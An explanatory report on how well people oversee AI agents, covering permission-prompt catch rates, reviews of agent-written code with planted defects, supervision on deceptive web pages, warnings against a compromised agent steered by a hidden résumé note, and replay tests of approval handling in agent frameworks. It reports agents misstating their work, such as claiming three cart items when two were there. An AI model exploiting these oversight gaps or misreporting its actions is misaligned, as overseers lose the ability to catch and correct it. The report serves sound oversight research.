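Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop is a comparison between different people. That comparison is fair if the vendor placed the commands at random, but otherwise the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic does not report how the vendor chose each command's position or how many testers were in each group.

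Even a fair comparison would leave two explanations for the fall. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester may be tired, or may have reasonably concluded that the prompts in this environment are harmless. A break halfway through should help with tiredness but would do little to change that expectation. Airports treat the problem as one of tiredness. According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes an analysis of planted images in which the catch rate fell by 2% after ten minutes of high workload, and then fell faster. That early decline is much smaller than the drop from 17% to 5%, but screeners are trained for the task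 and search for threats as their main job.

### Comparing people and software on the same commands

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester denied | 137 | 6 | 143 |
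| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The tester and the classifier judged the same commands, so McNemar's test is the appropriate way to compare their percentages. It uses only the commands on which they disagreed, leaving out the 137 that both stopped and the 110 that both let through, because those are no evidence of which is better. A standard comparison of two percentages assumes that they come from separate samples.

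That leaves 806 disagreements. If people and auto mode had equal catch rates, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and about 403 would favour each side. The test measures how far the actual split departs from that:

χ² = (800 − 6)² ÷ (800 + 6) ≈ 782

If the catch rates were equal, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only about one time in 20, so a value of 782 practically rules out chance. The size of the difference is more informative. Auto mode's catch rate was 75.4 percentage points higher (95% interval roughly 72.7 to 78.1).

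The calculation assumes that the 1,053 pairs are independent, and they may not be. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only nine, and auto mode always blocked eight and always missed the ninth, it would also score about 89%, but the experiment would have tested nine commands rather than about a thousand. A more careful analysis would probably still find a large gap, but the interval around it might be wider.

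The table also suggests how much a person adds to the classifier. If either a tester or auto mode could stop a command, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is six more than auto mode alone. Testers denied about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they helped least with the commands it missed. Similarly, *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* found that having two observers check the same bags lowered the miss rate only slightly, because they tended to miss the same weapons. A person who saw only a few difficult cases each day might do better than the testers here, but the experiment didn't include anyone who worked that way.

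### How far to trust the result

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells Claude Code. It also chose the comparison and published the result in its announcement of the new default. A vendor recorded the answers, which reduces the concern about bias a little, but the announcement omits the commands and the testers' instructions. It describes the participants inconsistently, as professional testers in the text and as developers in the caption of a chart that software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog.

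Willison agrees with the main conclusion that asking people to confirm every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, which he considers the greatest risk.

The missing false-denial rates are a more serious problem than the company's interest, because auto mode could in principle have reached 89% by blocking nearly everything. That is unlikely, because Anthropic had previously reported that auto mode blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in production traffic while missing 17% of harmful ones. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites those figures, but they come from different data. There is no such figure for the testers. If they denied 3% of harmless prompts, the share of all prompts that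 Claude Code users deny, their d′ would be about 0.8, a weak but real ability to tell harmful commands from harmless ones. If they denied 13.6% of harmless prompts, their d′ would be zero.

The testers also had little to lose, because nothing they cared about was on the machine, and the unfamiliar codebase made it harder to know which files mattered. Developers working on their own projects might be more careful. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* supports this, as it found that rewards weaken the rarity effect. But developers with a lot at stake also approve actions without a close look. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), most respondents were very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets and unsafe commands. Yet among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without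 close review. The catch rate for developers at work could well be higher than 13.6%, but no one has shown how much higher.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), an independent experiment, found something similar with a different kind of attack. Its 303 participants did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, debugging code or managing email, with the help of a compromised agent and no mention of security. In one scenario, a note hidden in a résumé steered the agent's hiring advice. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, although 75.3% had felt confident that they could perceive AI risks. Technical experts were often more susceptible than other people, apparently because they trusted the agent's process and looked less closely at its content. These attacks were subtler than a clearly dangerous command, and most did not arrive as permission requests, so the percentage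 isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's. But the result makes it harder to dismiss the low human catch rate as a product of Anthropic's interests.

### A browser game with 409,000 decisions

Wauters, a developer, published a browser game on scalex.dev that gives players 60 seconds to approve or deny a coding agent's commands. Some are routine, and others would steal credentials or wipe the disk. The site's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, or about ten decisions per run. Roughly 34% of the commands were threats.

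| Kind of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Data theft or code execution | Contacting an unknown server | 33.4% |
| Reaching outside the project | Reading cloud credentials | 35.0% |

Players most often missed the command `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. It looks like a routine analysis, but `npm run` executes whatever script the project has stored under that name. In the game, the script sent data to an outside server, and the log just above the prompt showed the script's contents. Two other commands, with the script names "setup" and "deploy", worked the same way. Players missed the three commands in 52.5% of 9,482 decisions, compared with 28.4% for all other data-theft attacks. These misses count as failures,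 not gaps, because the evidence was on the screen.

Players also blocked many harmless commands. They denied 59% of requests to use an internal package server, 45% of requests to delete a folder of build output and 43% of requests to free a network port. Wauters picked these as examples of commands that players routinely blocked and gives no overall false-denial rate, so the typical rate is presumably lower. Players approved reading the shell's settings file, `.zshrc`, 45.9% of the time. The game counted these approvals as misses, but the right decision depends on whether the developer keeps passwords in that file, which players weren't told.

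Several of the statistics have unclear denominators:

- Wauters gives the average player's "accuracy" as 66.3% and equates it with missing one threat in three. Accuracy would ordinarily include harmless commands as well.
- Some 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. The second figure is probably a share of all players, though it could be a share of the first group.
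- The 28.4% miss rate covers "every other exfiltration-style attack", which Wauters doesn't list. The numbers are consistent with these being the rest of the data-theft row in the table, if the three script commands supplied about a fifth of its decisions.
- The 40,000 are runs, not people. Someone who played five times counts five times and had a chance to learn the answers.

The data have other weaknesses. Scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* mentions that some players sent invented scores straight to the server, including one who claimed 465 commands in a minute. Wauters does not say whether the statistics exclude these scores. The scoring also changed. In *Show HN*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Wirbelwind confirms that players could at first earn a perfect security score by denying everything as fast as possible, and that the game's developer reduced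 the reward after a user pointed this out.

Miss rates fell over the first few commands and then rose towards the end of a run. Wauters interprets the rise as a sign of fatigue but acknowledges that players may have been rushing to beat the clock. Rushing seems more likely, because a run lasted only a minute.

### Why the two catch rates differ

People caught 13.6% of the threats in Anthropic's experiment and about two-thirds of those in the game. Anthropic used clearly dangerous commands, and players caught about 88% of the game's obviously destructive ones, so the gap is wider when similar commands are compared. Harder commands therefore can't explain the low score in Anthropic's experiment, unless Anthropic's standard for "clearly dangerous" was very different from the game's.

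Time pressure doesn't explain it either, because the players had 60 seconds for a whole run, which should have made them miss more. The more likely causes are how often threats appeared, whether people expected them, and what else they had to do.

A third of the game's commands were threats, but each tester saw only one among possibly dozens of ordinary prompts. In the baggage experiments, cutting the frequency of targets from half to about one in a hundred raised the miss rate by just over 20 percentage points, which would account for less than a third of the gap of roughly 75 points. Rarity may have a larger effect when it is more extreme. In a phone game about baggage screening, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found only 27% of items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and 92% of those that appeared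 more than 1% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

The players also knew that they were looking for threats, and the game penalised mistakes immediately. Judging commands was their only task, while the testers were trying to finish a coding task that the prompts interrupted. No experiment on permission requests has yet varied these conditions one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes.

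Players caught 88% of the obvious threats, and auto mode caught 89% of Anthropic's commands. The commands were different and players' vigilance also led them to deny safe ones, so these figures aren't evidence that people can match the classifier. But they do suggest that the testers' 13.6% reflects their situation more than an inability to recognise a dangerous command. The testers' situation is the relevant one for a team deciding whether to rely on permission prompts during ordinary coding. A team that employs someone only to review high-risk actions could learn more from the game.

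### Designing a better test

The obvious next experiment would keep Anthropic's commands and vary the conditions. Researchers could warn half the participants that some requests may be harmful, and within each half show some people one planted request and others many. They should analyze each person's first planted request, because people who notice one become suspicious. The experiment would need about 610 people per group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 14% from one of 20% at the usual 5% significance level.

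The experiment should also include matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests to measure the false-denial rate, which Anthropic's study lacks. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses such pairs to test automated reviewers. One reviewer, TS-Guard, blocked 38.9% of all commands in one set of tasks, but it stopped the command that caused the harm in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks. It also wrongly blocked 8.8% of the harmless counterparts. Its denial rate alone would have made it seem more effective than it was. A human reviewer can produce the same pattern by denying whatever looks technical.

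The planted requests need to fit the session. One commenter in the *Show HN* discussion complained that the game jumps between unrelated commands, and suggested a long run of edits to one file followed by a request to publish the package. That would test whether people notice a change in risk after a routine has set in. Before the experiment, independent judges could read complete sessions and try to pick out the planted request. If they spot it because it is unrelated to the task, it needs rewriting. The set should also include harder cases than a command to erase the disk. Ji and colleagues chose cases of ambiguous authorisation for their test of auto mode, but cases as ambiguous as the `.zshrc` one need more context before anyone can score them.

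Planted requests are better for measuring oversight than for improving it. Researchers have tried several remedies for the rarity effect, including second observers and forced delays. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tested increased the detection of rare targets. That remedy, bursts of frequent targets with feedback on each answer, also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases among scans was no better at revealing cancers than having two people read the scans. If a team tells reviewers about each planted request straight afterwards, as airports do, it trains them while measuring them, so their scores may overstate how well they would handle a harmful request that came without warning.

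A small team that can't recruit a thousand testers can spread planted requests over a year. Twelve developers who each receive one a month would produce 144 decisions, and the requests would stay rare enough to be a surprise. If decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the team could estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about 12 percentage points. It could tell whether its reviewers stop most harmful requests or hardly any, but it couldn't detect a small improvement from one year to the next.

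## Laboratory studies of people reviewing an agent's work

A reviewer who receives a permission request has one action to approve or deny. Reviewing finished work is more open-ended. Suppose the agent had cleared the developer's disk without asking, then reported that it had removed some old files and freed 40 gigabytes. The developer would have to think of what might have gone wrong, find evidence that could show it, and interpret that evidence correctly. Checking the amount of free space would never reveal the loss of the measurements, but checking the list of deleted folders might.

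A test of review has to record what people checked as well as what they concluded, and allow for the effort involved. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) reports that AI assistance increased people's workload when they were trying to understand code, regardless of the size of the code or their experience. It attributes the increase to their having to follow the code while comparing the AI's output with their own understanding.

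### How 43 of 71 silent defects got through

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, traced people's reviews of an agent's code from the first check to the final repair. The 36 participants knew at least basic Python, and each did six short programming tasks, such as totalling a member's charges. A coding agent wrote code directly into the file, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass hidden automated checks before they could hand in a task. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

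The researchers controlled what the agent produced. Each participant received two pieces of correct code, two with an error that made the checks fail, and two with a silent defect, meaning an error the checks did not catch. When the checks failed, a comment explained the problem. The order of the three conditions varied between participants. One person did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 cases.

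Participants repaired the defect in 28 of the 71 cases, or 39%. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by a refund of the same amount would have exposed the error, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have exposed it.

The researchers reconstructed each case from the participants' messages to the agent, the code they ran and the interface logs:

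| Stage | Cases that reached it | Why some went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 | 6 relied on the required checks alone |
| Checked something else as well | 65 | 23 made only generic checks |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 5 checked a risk unrelated to the defect |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | 5 did not see what the evidence meant |
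| Recognised the defect | 30 | 4 did not manage to repair it |
| Repaired the defect | 26 | |

In the two remaining cases, participants repaired the defect without a targeted test. According to the paper's text, both did so by reading and editing the code, but according to a figure caption, one repair came from a generic check. The boundaries between stages are also a little uncertain, because a second researcher coded about a quarter of the material and agreed with the first on 75% of that portion (weighted kappa 0.63).

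Participants most often failed by making extra checks that didn't address a risk specific to the task. In 29 of the 43 failures, they either stopped at the required checks (six cases) or made only generic ones, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code. Once participants had examined a task-specific risk, about seven in eight got through each of the later stages. Telling reviewers to check more would therefore address only the six cases without extra checks, because most of the others needed a better idea of what to check.

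Some participants left that decision to the agent by asking it to handle edge cases or write the tests. Dissanayake and colleagues don't object to this in principle, but argue that its value depends on whether the person understands what the tests cover. An agent that failed to subtract refunds may also leave them out of its tests.

The 39% catch rate depends on how the researchers defined success and which defects they chose. Participants had to hand in working code, so the four failed repairs counted as misses. A reviewer who could send the work back could have stopped those too, making 32 catches out of 71, or 45%. The choice of defects had a much larger effect. Nine of twelve participants repaired the billing error, but only one of twelve noticed and fixed a scheduling function that wrongly merged classes when one began just as another ended. Testing only the billing error would have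 given a catch rate of 75%, and testing only the scheduling error would have given 8%.

Beginners repaired 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The paper doesn't report how often participants altered code that was already correct, so the study has no equivalent of a false-denial rate.

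The participants also knew that the tasks didn't matter outside the laboratory. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and that a serious one would have received more checking. But six short tasks can't show whether people would keep checking as carefully over a working day. Dissanayake and colleagues cite Fan and colleagues' *When Help Hurts* (2026) as evidence that repeated checking adds mental load and contributes to fatigue.

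### Confidence, time and other signs of scrutiny

Reviewers' confidence was a poor guide to the quality of their reviews. This matters to teams that can't plant defects in everyday work, because the easiest other way to identify weak reviews is to ask reviewers how sure they are. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had failed to repair the defect. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when they succeeded and 4.12 when they failed.

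In the experiment by Li and colleagues, in which people worked with a secretly compromised agent, general confidence also did not predict who noticed the attacks. Participants who were confident beforehand that they could identify problems with AI noticed 8.0% of the attacks, and the less confident noticed 8.9%. How often people said they double-checked AI output made no difference either.

Asking reviewers how thoroughly they had checked was somewhat better than asking how confident they felt for telling whether they had repaired a defect. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they repaired a silent defect and 3.49 when they didn't. The rating was useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks, because people used the scale differently. Sixteen participants repaired one of their two silent defects and missed the other. Ten of them gave the higher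 thoroughness rating to the one they repaired, and only one did the reverse. These ratings had no consequences, but people would have a reason to inflate them if an employer used them to judge reviewers.

Time spent differed more clearly between successes and failures. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of that difference must come from repairing and retesting the code after finding the defect, so it doesn't measure how much longer people looked before they noticed anything.

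A fixed minimum review time would also work badly. The billing task had the highest catch rate but took the least time, at 6.1 minutes on average. The scheduling task, in which eleven of twelve people failed, took 8.7 minutes. A rule that flagged any review shorter than seven minutes would target the task on which people did best. Teams can make better use of review time by comparing it with the same person's usual time on similar tasks and inspecting the unusually quick reviews.

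Participants who repaired a defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They may have been reading or thinking, so software that treats an idle keyboard as inattention could flag the more careful reviewers.

The researchers also tracked participants' eyes with smart glasses and recorded their heart and breathing with a watch. Neither method reliably indicated good review. Across all silent-defect tasks, people who repaired the defect shifted their gaze less often. But the sixteen people who succeeded on one task and failed on another shifted their gaze more often when they succeeded. The first result apparently reflected differences between people more than how well they were reviewing.

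### Displays that make the work easier to follow

A display could point reviewers to what they should check if they struggle to choose. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, which reports three studies of twelve people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and produces a trace listing its steps with explanations and screenshots.

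In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and supervised it using the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none got the right answer. In a different task, the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, according to the trace. The participant believed this, although the cart held only two.

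The aquarium task also shows why finished work can be hard to score. The three people who noticed that ticket prices varied by day wanted to use different figures: an average, the highest price or the weekend price. In the recipe task, one of the same three people saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and decided that five was enough. A tester who had set one correct answer in advance would have marked some of these decisions as errors, even though they reflected what the participants wanted.

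The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A citation display explained the answer in a short text linked to screenshots. A specification display listed the requirements for the answer and the agent's assumptions, such as that a family would bring no guests. Participants recognised 39% of faulty answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. The specification also took the longest to review. Each display was used with different tasks, so the specification may have scored highest because its tasks were easier.

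Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows that the agent visited a sensible website and looked up a price, but not that it read the wrong price.

For the third study, the researchers added the specification to the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. The new display marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the result was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong. They used the ordinary display for four answers and the new one for the rest.

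Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary display and 37 of 48 with the new one. The paper's averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, but rejected two correct answers with the ordinary display and none with the new one. The new display therefore did not improve the catch rate in this sample, though it may have prevented a few false denials.

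The new display did seem to save time. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues express these differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. For time, g is −0.65 (95% interval −1.54 to 0.12), so there may be no real saving. For confidence, g is 0.85 (95% interval 0.01 to 1.88). That interval barely excludes zero, and the paper makes many such comparisons.

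Several things could explain why the catch rate did not improve. Participants could use the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. The sample was also too small to rule out a useful gain. The ticks are another likely cause. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so the display showed a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. The researchers suggest these ticks may have contributed to the higher confidence.

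Hossain and colleagues' approval interface, by contrast, drew on software records of what the agent had done. Such independent records are preferable because a summary of the agent's account cannot correct an error in that account.

### Watching an agent on deceptive web pages

People can also review a task while it is running and step in before the agent finishes. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested this on web pages containing dark patterns, which are designs that push users into choices they might not otherwise make. Their 16 examples included preselected settings, confusing wording and easily overlooked terms. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on the other eight. The researchers did not tell participants the study was about deceptive design.

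Participants supervised the agent by watching a recording of it. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the rest. Averaged over the 16 tasks, they avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. The paper reports that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but its table shows that avoidance was higher with supervision in ten, the same in four and lower in two. Each percentage is based on only about eleven people.

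Much of this improvement may be due to the agent. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations without supervision and stopped to ask the user in the other five. If the recordings showed the same behaviour, a supervisor could do well on those 11 tasks just by letting the recording play. People supervising the agent avoided the manipulation 98% of the time on these tasks, compared with 90% for people working alone.

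The other five tasks are a better test of the supervisor. In these, people avoided the manipulation 33% of the time when working alone and 54% when supervising. Avoidance rose from 33% to 80% for settings selected in advance, but fell from 40% to 25% for pages that misled users into thinking they had to register. The pause may have helped by drawing attention to the right moment, since Tang and colleagues observed that participants almost always examined an action when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation.

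People also avoided manipulations by ending the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. The study had no web pages without manipulations for comparison, so it cannot show how often people would have ended harmless tasks for the same reason.

Participants were safer when supervising the agent than when working alone, but they noticed less. They reported no awareness of a dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Several said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen participants had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and eight described switching between its written plan and its actions on the page. Avoiding a harm is therefore weak evidence that the supervisor understood the danger.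 If the agent had paused less often, the same supervisors might have done much worse.

### Warnings, failures and feedback

Another approach is to warn people that the agent may be wrong. Li and colleagues randomly assigned their 303 participants to one of three warnings. The mildest was a notice at the start of the experiment. The next placed a small icon and a warning beside each of the agent's replies. The strongest interrupted people when the agent's output was suspicious and made them acknowledge the alert before continuing.

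The 8.6% noticing rate comes from the group given only the opening notice. The rate was 20% with the constant reminder and 25% with the interruption. The share of people who could also describe what had gone wrong appears to have risen from 2.7% with the mildest warning to 17.2% with the strongest.

The size of the effect is hard to judge because the paper's text describes three groups of about 100 people, while its tables give groups of 183, 60 and 60. The percentages may also refer to tasks rather than people, since each person did three tasks and another table counts 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack. With groups of 60, chance could easily explain the difference between 20% and 25%, so there is no good evidence that interrupting people works better than reminding them constantly.

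The study had no group without a warning and no group with an honest agent. Participants reported afterwards whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable, and "unsure" counted as noticing. Stronger warnings may have made people more willing to say yes without making them better at recognising an attack. The answers also don't show whether anyone prevented harm. The interrupting alert had an unusual advantage because it appeared when the output really was suspicious. A detector in ordinary use would also raise false alarms, and people would learn to ignore some of them.

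Warnings seemed to help most when the output was easy to check. Between the mildest and strongest warnings, the share of people who noticed a problem rose from 6% to 40% for a cover letter and from 10% to 50% for a web search, but only from 8% to 15% for travel planning and from 9% to 15% for email. Checking a letter may only require reading it, while checking an email agent means comparing several messages and the agent's actions. Each figure for the strongest warning probably comes from about 20 people, so 15% would be about three people.

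Participants who did not notice the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, especially if they had received one of the stronger warnings. Some took the alerts as evidence that the system was protecting them, although it had only warned them to be careful and had not blocked the attack.

Showing people their own mistakes may be more effective. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed each participant how their solutions had performed. Participants then repaired silent defects in 18 of 35 cases (51%), up from 10 of 36 (28%). They recognised a defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%, although they made additional checks about as often as before (about 91% of cases, compared with 92%). When their checks produced revealing evidence, they understood it in 19 of 20 cases, up from 11 of 15 before the feedback.

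Every participant received these results, so the study cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. Some of the improvement may also come from knowing that the tasks contained traps. One participant said that an unexpected failure had made them suspect traps and check more carefully. Average confidence in silent-defect tasks fell only slightly, from 4.17 to 4.09.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its checks, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failed task and the defect. But those 11 cases come from six people, and across the whole study, participants repaired almost the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one.

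### Which changes improved detection

These four experiments measured different outcomes, so their percentages cannot be ranked. The table lists each experiment's result, other effects and most serious weakness.

| Change | Effect on detection | Other effects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing people their results (Dissanayake and colleagues) | Repairs rose from 28% to 51% | Little change in confidence | No group without feedback |
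| Listing requirements and assumptions (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 13 of 24 errors caught with either display | Faster error finding, more confidence in missed errors | Only twelve people |
| Supervising an agent instead of working alone (Tang and colleagues) | Avoidance rose from 33% to 54% in the five tasks where the agent probably paused | Less awareness of deceptive design | Skipping a task counted as success |
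| Giving stronger warnings (Li and colleagues) | Noticing rose from 8.6% to 20% or 25% | More trust among many who noticed nothing | No honest agent for comparison |

The strongest evidence that people got better at finding errors, whatever the cause, comes from the second round of programming tasks, where participants had to repair the code and not just suspect a problem. In the other experiments, participants could succeed by rejecting an answer, skipping a task or saying that something seemed odd. Only Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also reported how often people rejected good work.

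The new display may still be worth using, since a reviewer who finds the same errors in 15% less time can review more work. But a team that adopts it should watch for overconfidence and not treat reviewers' satisfaction as evidence of safety.

The list of requirements also addresses the main cause of failure in *Looks Fine to Me*, which was that reviewers chose the wrong thing to check. But the agent had already filled in its verdicts. An experiment could give one group that completed list and another group a blank one, on which reviewers would have to attach evidence for each requirement before ticking it. Both groups should receive correct work as well as faulty work. If 39% of people with the completed list repaired a silent defect, the experiment would need about 90 people in each group, reviewing one defect each, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%. It should also measure the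 extra time, because people may not use a blank list outside the laboratory if it doubles the length of every review.

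## Replay tests of whether a decision takes effect

A reviewer can find the error and give the right answer, but the harm can still happen if the software doesn't carry out that answer. A team can test this step without recruiting anyone, by supplying the answers itself and checking what the software does with them.

The basic method is a paired replay. When an agent asks for permission, the tester saves the state of the system and the exact action the agent proposed. The tester then runs the software twice from that point, once with Approve and once with Reject, and compares the results. For the request to delete old_results, the saved state would be a copy of the developer's disk. The folder should be gone after Approve and still there, with its files intact, after Reject.

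A tester needs both the approved and the denied runs because a program that ignores the decision can still pass one of them. A catch rate should be reported with a false-denial rate for the same reason. In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, a program that never acted prevented all 100 denied effects but completed none of the 100 approved actions, and a program that always acted did the reverse.

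The tester has to inspect the disk because the agent's report may be wrong. Comparing the agent's command with the approved one is also unreliable. *DelegationBench* counted a call as a match only if it reproduced the proposed call exactly, and this rule rejected 477 of 1,133 calls to the right tool. A human audit found that many of these rejections were mistaken, because the agent had expressed the same action differently.

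Testers need a record of each change as well as the final state, because software that sends a payment after a denial and then refunds it leaves the balance correct. An approval might also be reusable. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), an audit of agent software, tests for this by repeating an approved call, restoring an earlier saved state and trying again, and trying to use an approval for a different call. It replaces the language model with a stub, so the results don't vary with a model's output.

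### Two duties and a list of pending work

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* defines two requirements for the software. The first, refusal safety, forbids any effect the person has denied, including one the software later reverses. The second, bounded authorization completeness, requires the software to finish every approved action within a set number of steps, as long as the action is still authorised and possible and any conditions on the approval still hold.

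The second duty matters for safety because the approved action sometimes prevents harm. In the paper's invented opening example, an officer approves cancelling two military strikes, but the agent cancels only one. Leaving approved actions unfinished also tends to produce more permission requests, which can add to approval fatigue.

To keep track of the second duty, the researchers define the work still pending at any point in a run:

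P(τ) = A<sub>latest(τ)</sub> ∖ done(τ)

Here τ is the record of the run so far, A is the set of actions that the person's latest decision authorises, and done is the set of actions that the system's state shows to be complete. The symbol ∖ means "leaving out", so the pending work is every authorised action that is not yet complete.

Suppose a customer approves cancelling orders A and B but refuses a change of address. Once the software has cancelled A, only B is pending. If the agent claims to have cancelled B but the order is still active, B remains pending. If the customer then withdraws the approval for B, the latest decision covers only A, which is already cancelled, so nothing is pending. The refusal of the address change applies throughout.

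An agent might not have carried out an approved action because the action had become impossible. To rule this out, the researchers copied the state in which the agent had stopped and ran the action there. If it worked, the agent could have completed it.

### What the models left unfinished

The researchers first tested whether language models would request the right actions after a decision. They used the tools of τ-bench Retail, a simulated online shop in which an agent cancels orders, exchanges items and changes addresses. Three models each handled 100 cases twice, once with the decision Approve and once with Reject.

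The models executed nothing that the person had denied in 300 Reject runs, and they left seven of 300 approvals unfinished. GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96 approvals, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100. The result on denials is encouraging, but each model's 95% Wilson interval still includes failure rates up to 3.7%. The models also executed nothing denied in a separate set of 72 Reject runs, where the researchers added pressures such as an urgent shipping deadline or an earlier, outdated approval.

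Only some of the seven unfinished approvals are clear errors. In one, the agent confused the address on a customer's profile with the address on an order. In another, it cancelled one order and asked again about a second that the customer had already approved. But in a third, it disclosed a price difference on an exchange and asked for confirmation, which a customer might well want. The researchers count all seven as unfinished and discuss justified questions separately, so the 2.3% is better read as a measure of incomplete work than as an error rate.

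In a larger set of 3,300 approval-only runs, which included several ways of wording the approval, the models left 68 runs (2.1%) unfinished. When the message restated exactly which actions the person had approved, GPT-6.1-Sol completed all 150 runs, up from 142 of 150 on the same tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 still left six of 150 unfinished with that wording. All three models completed all 150 runs when they received a running list of approved and completed actions. These comparisons were exploratory, and GPT-6.1-Sol's gain came from only three of the 30 tasks, so chance could explain it.

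### Approvals that the framework lost

Even when a model requests the right action, the harness can fail to carry it out. Many developers build their harness on a framework, a ready-made package that handles tool calls, pauses and approvals. The researchers tested several frameworks, using the same proposed actions and the same human answers for each.

Two order cancellations were proposed at once in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), version 2.14.0, and both were approved. When the approvals arrived in one reply, ADK carried out only one cancellation. This happened in all three tasks with each of the three models. When the approvals arrived in separate replies, whether one after another or in parallel, ADK carried out both cancellations. The log contained two requests and two approvals in every case, so an auditor who read only the approvals would have seen nothing wrong. Two approvals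 can easily be pending at once, because ADK has tried to run requested tools in parallel since version 1.10.0, according to Google's *Increase tool performance with parallel execution*.

CrewAI, another framework, failed to act on some approvals after a pause. The fault affected workflows with a join (a step that waits for several parallel branches to finish) and workflows with a router (a step that chooses the next branch). When one branch had finished and the other was waiting for a person, CrewAI 1.15.37 saved the finished branch's result and later recorded the person's approval, but on resuming it no longer counted the approved branch as pending. It failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. It blocked the action in all 672 runs where the person rejected it, so it would have scored perfectly on a test of refusals alone.

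The 50% figure comes from the test design. The researchers repeated 42 proposals under different conditions, and the 336 omissions work out to exactly eight per proposal. This suggests that certain kinds of pause fail every time and others never do. A team might therefore see the fault constantly or never, depending on which kinds of pause it uses.

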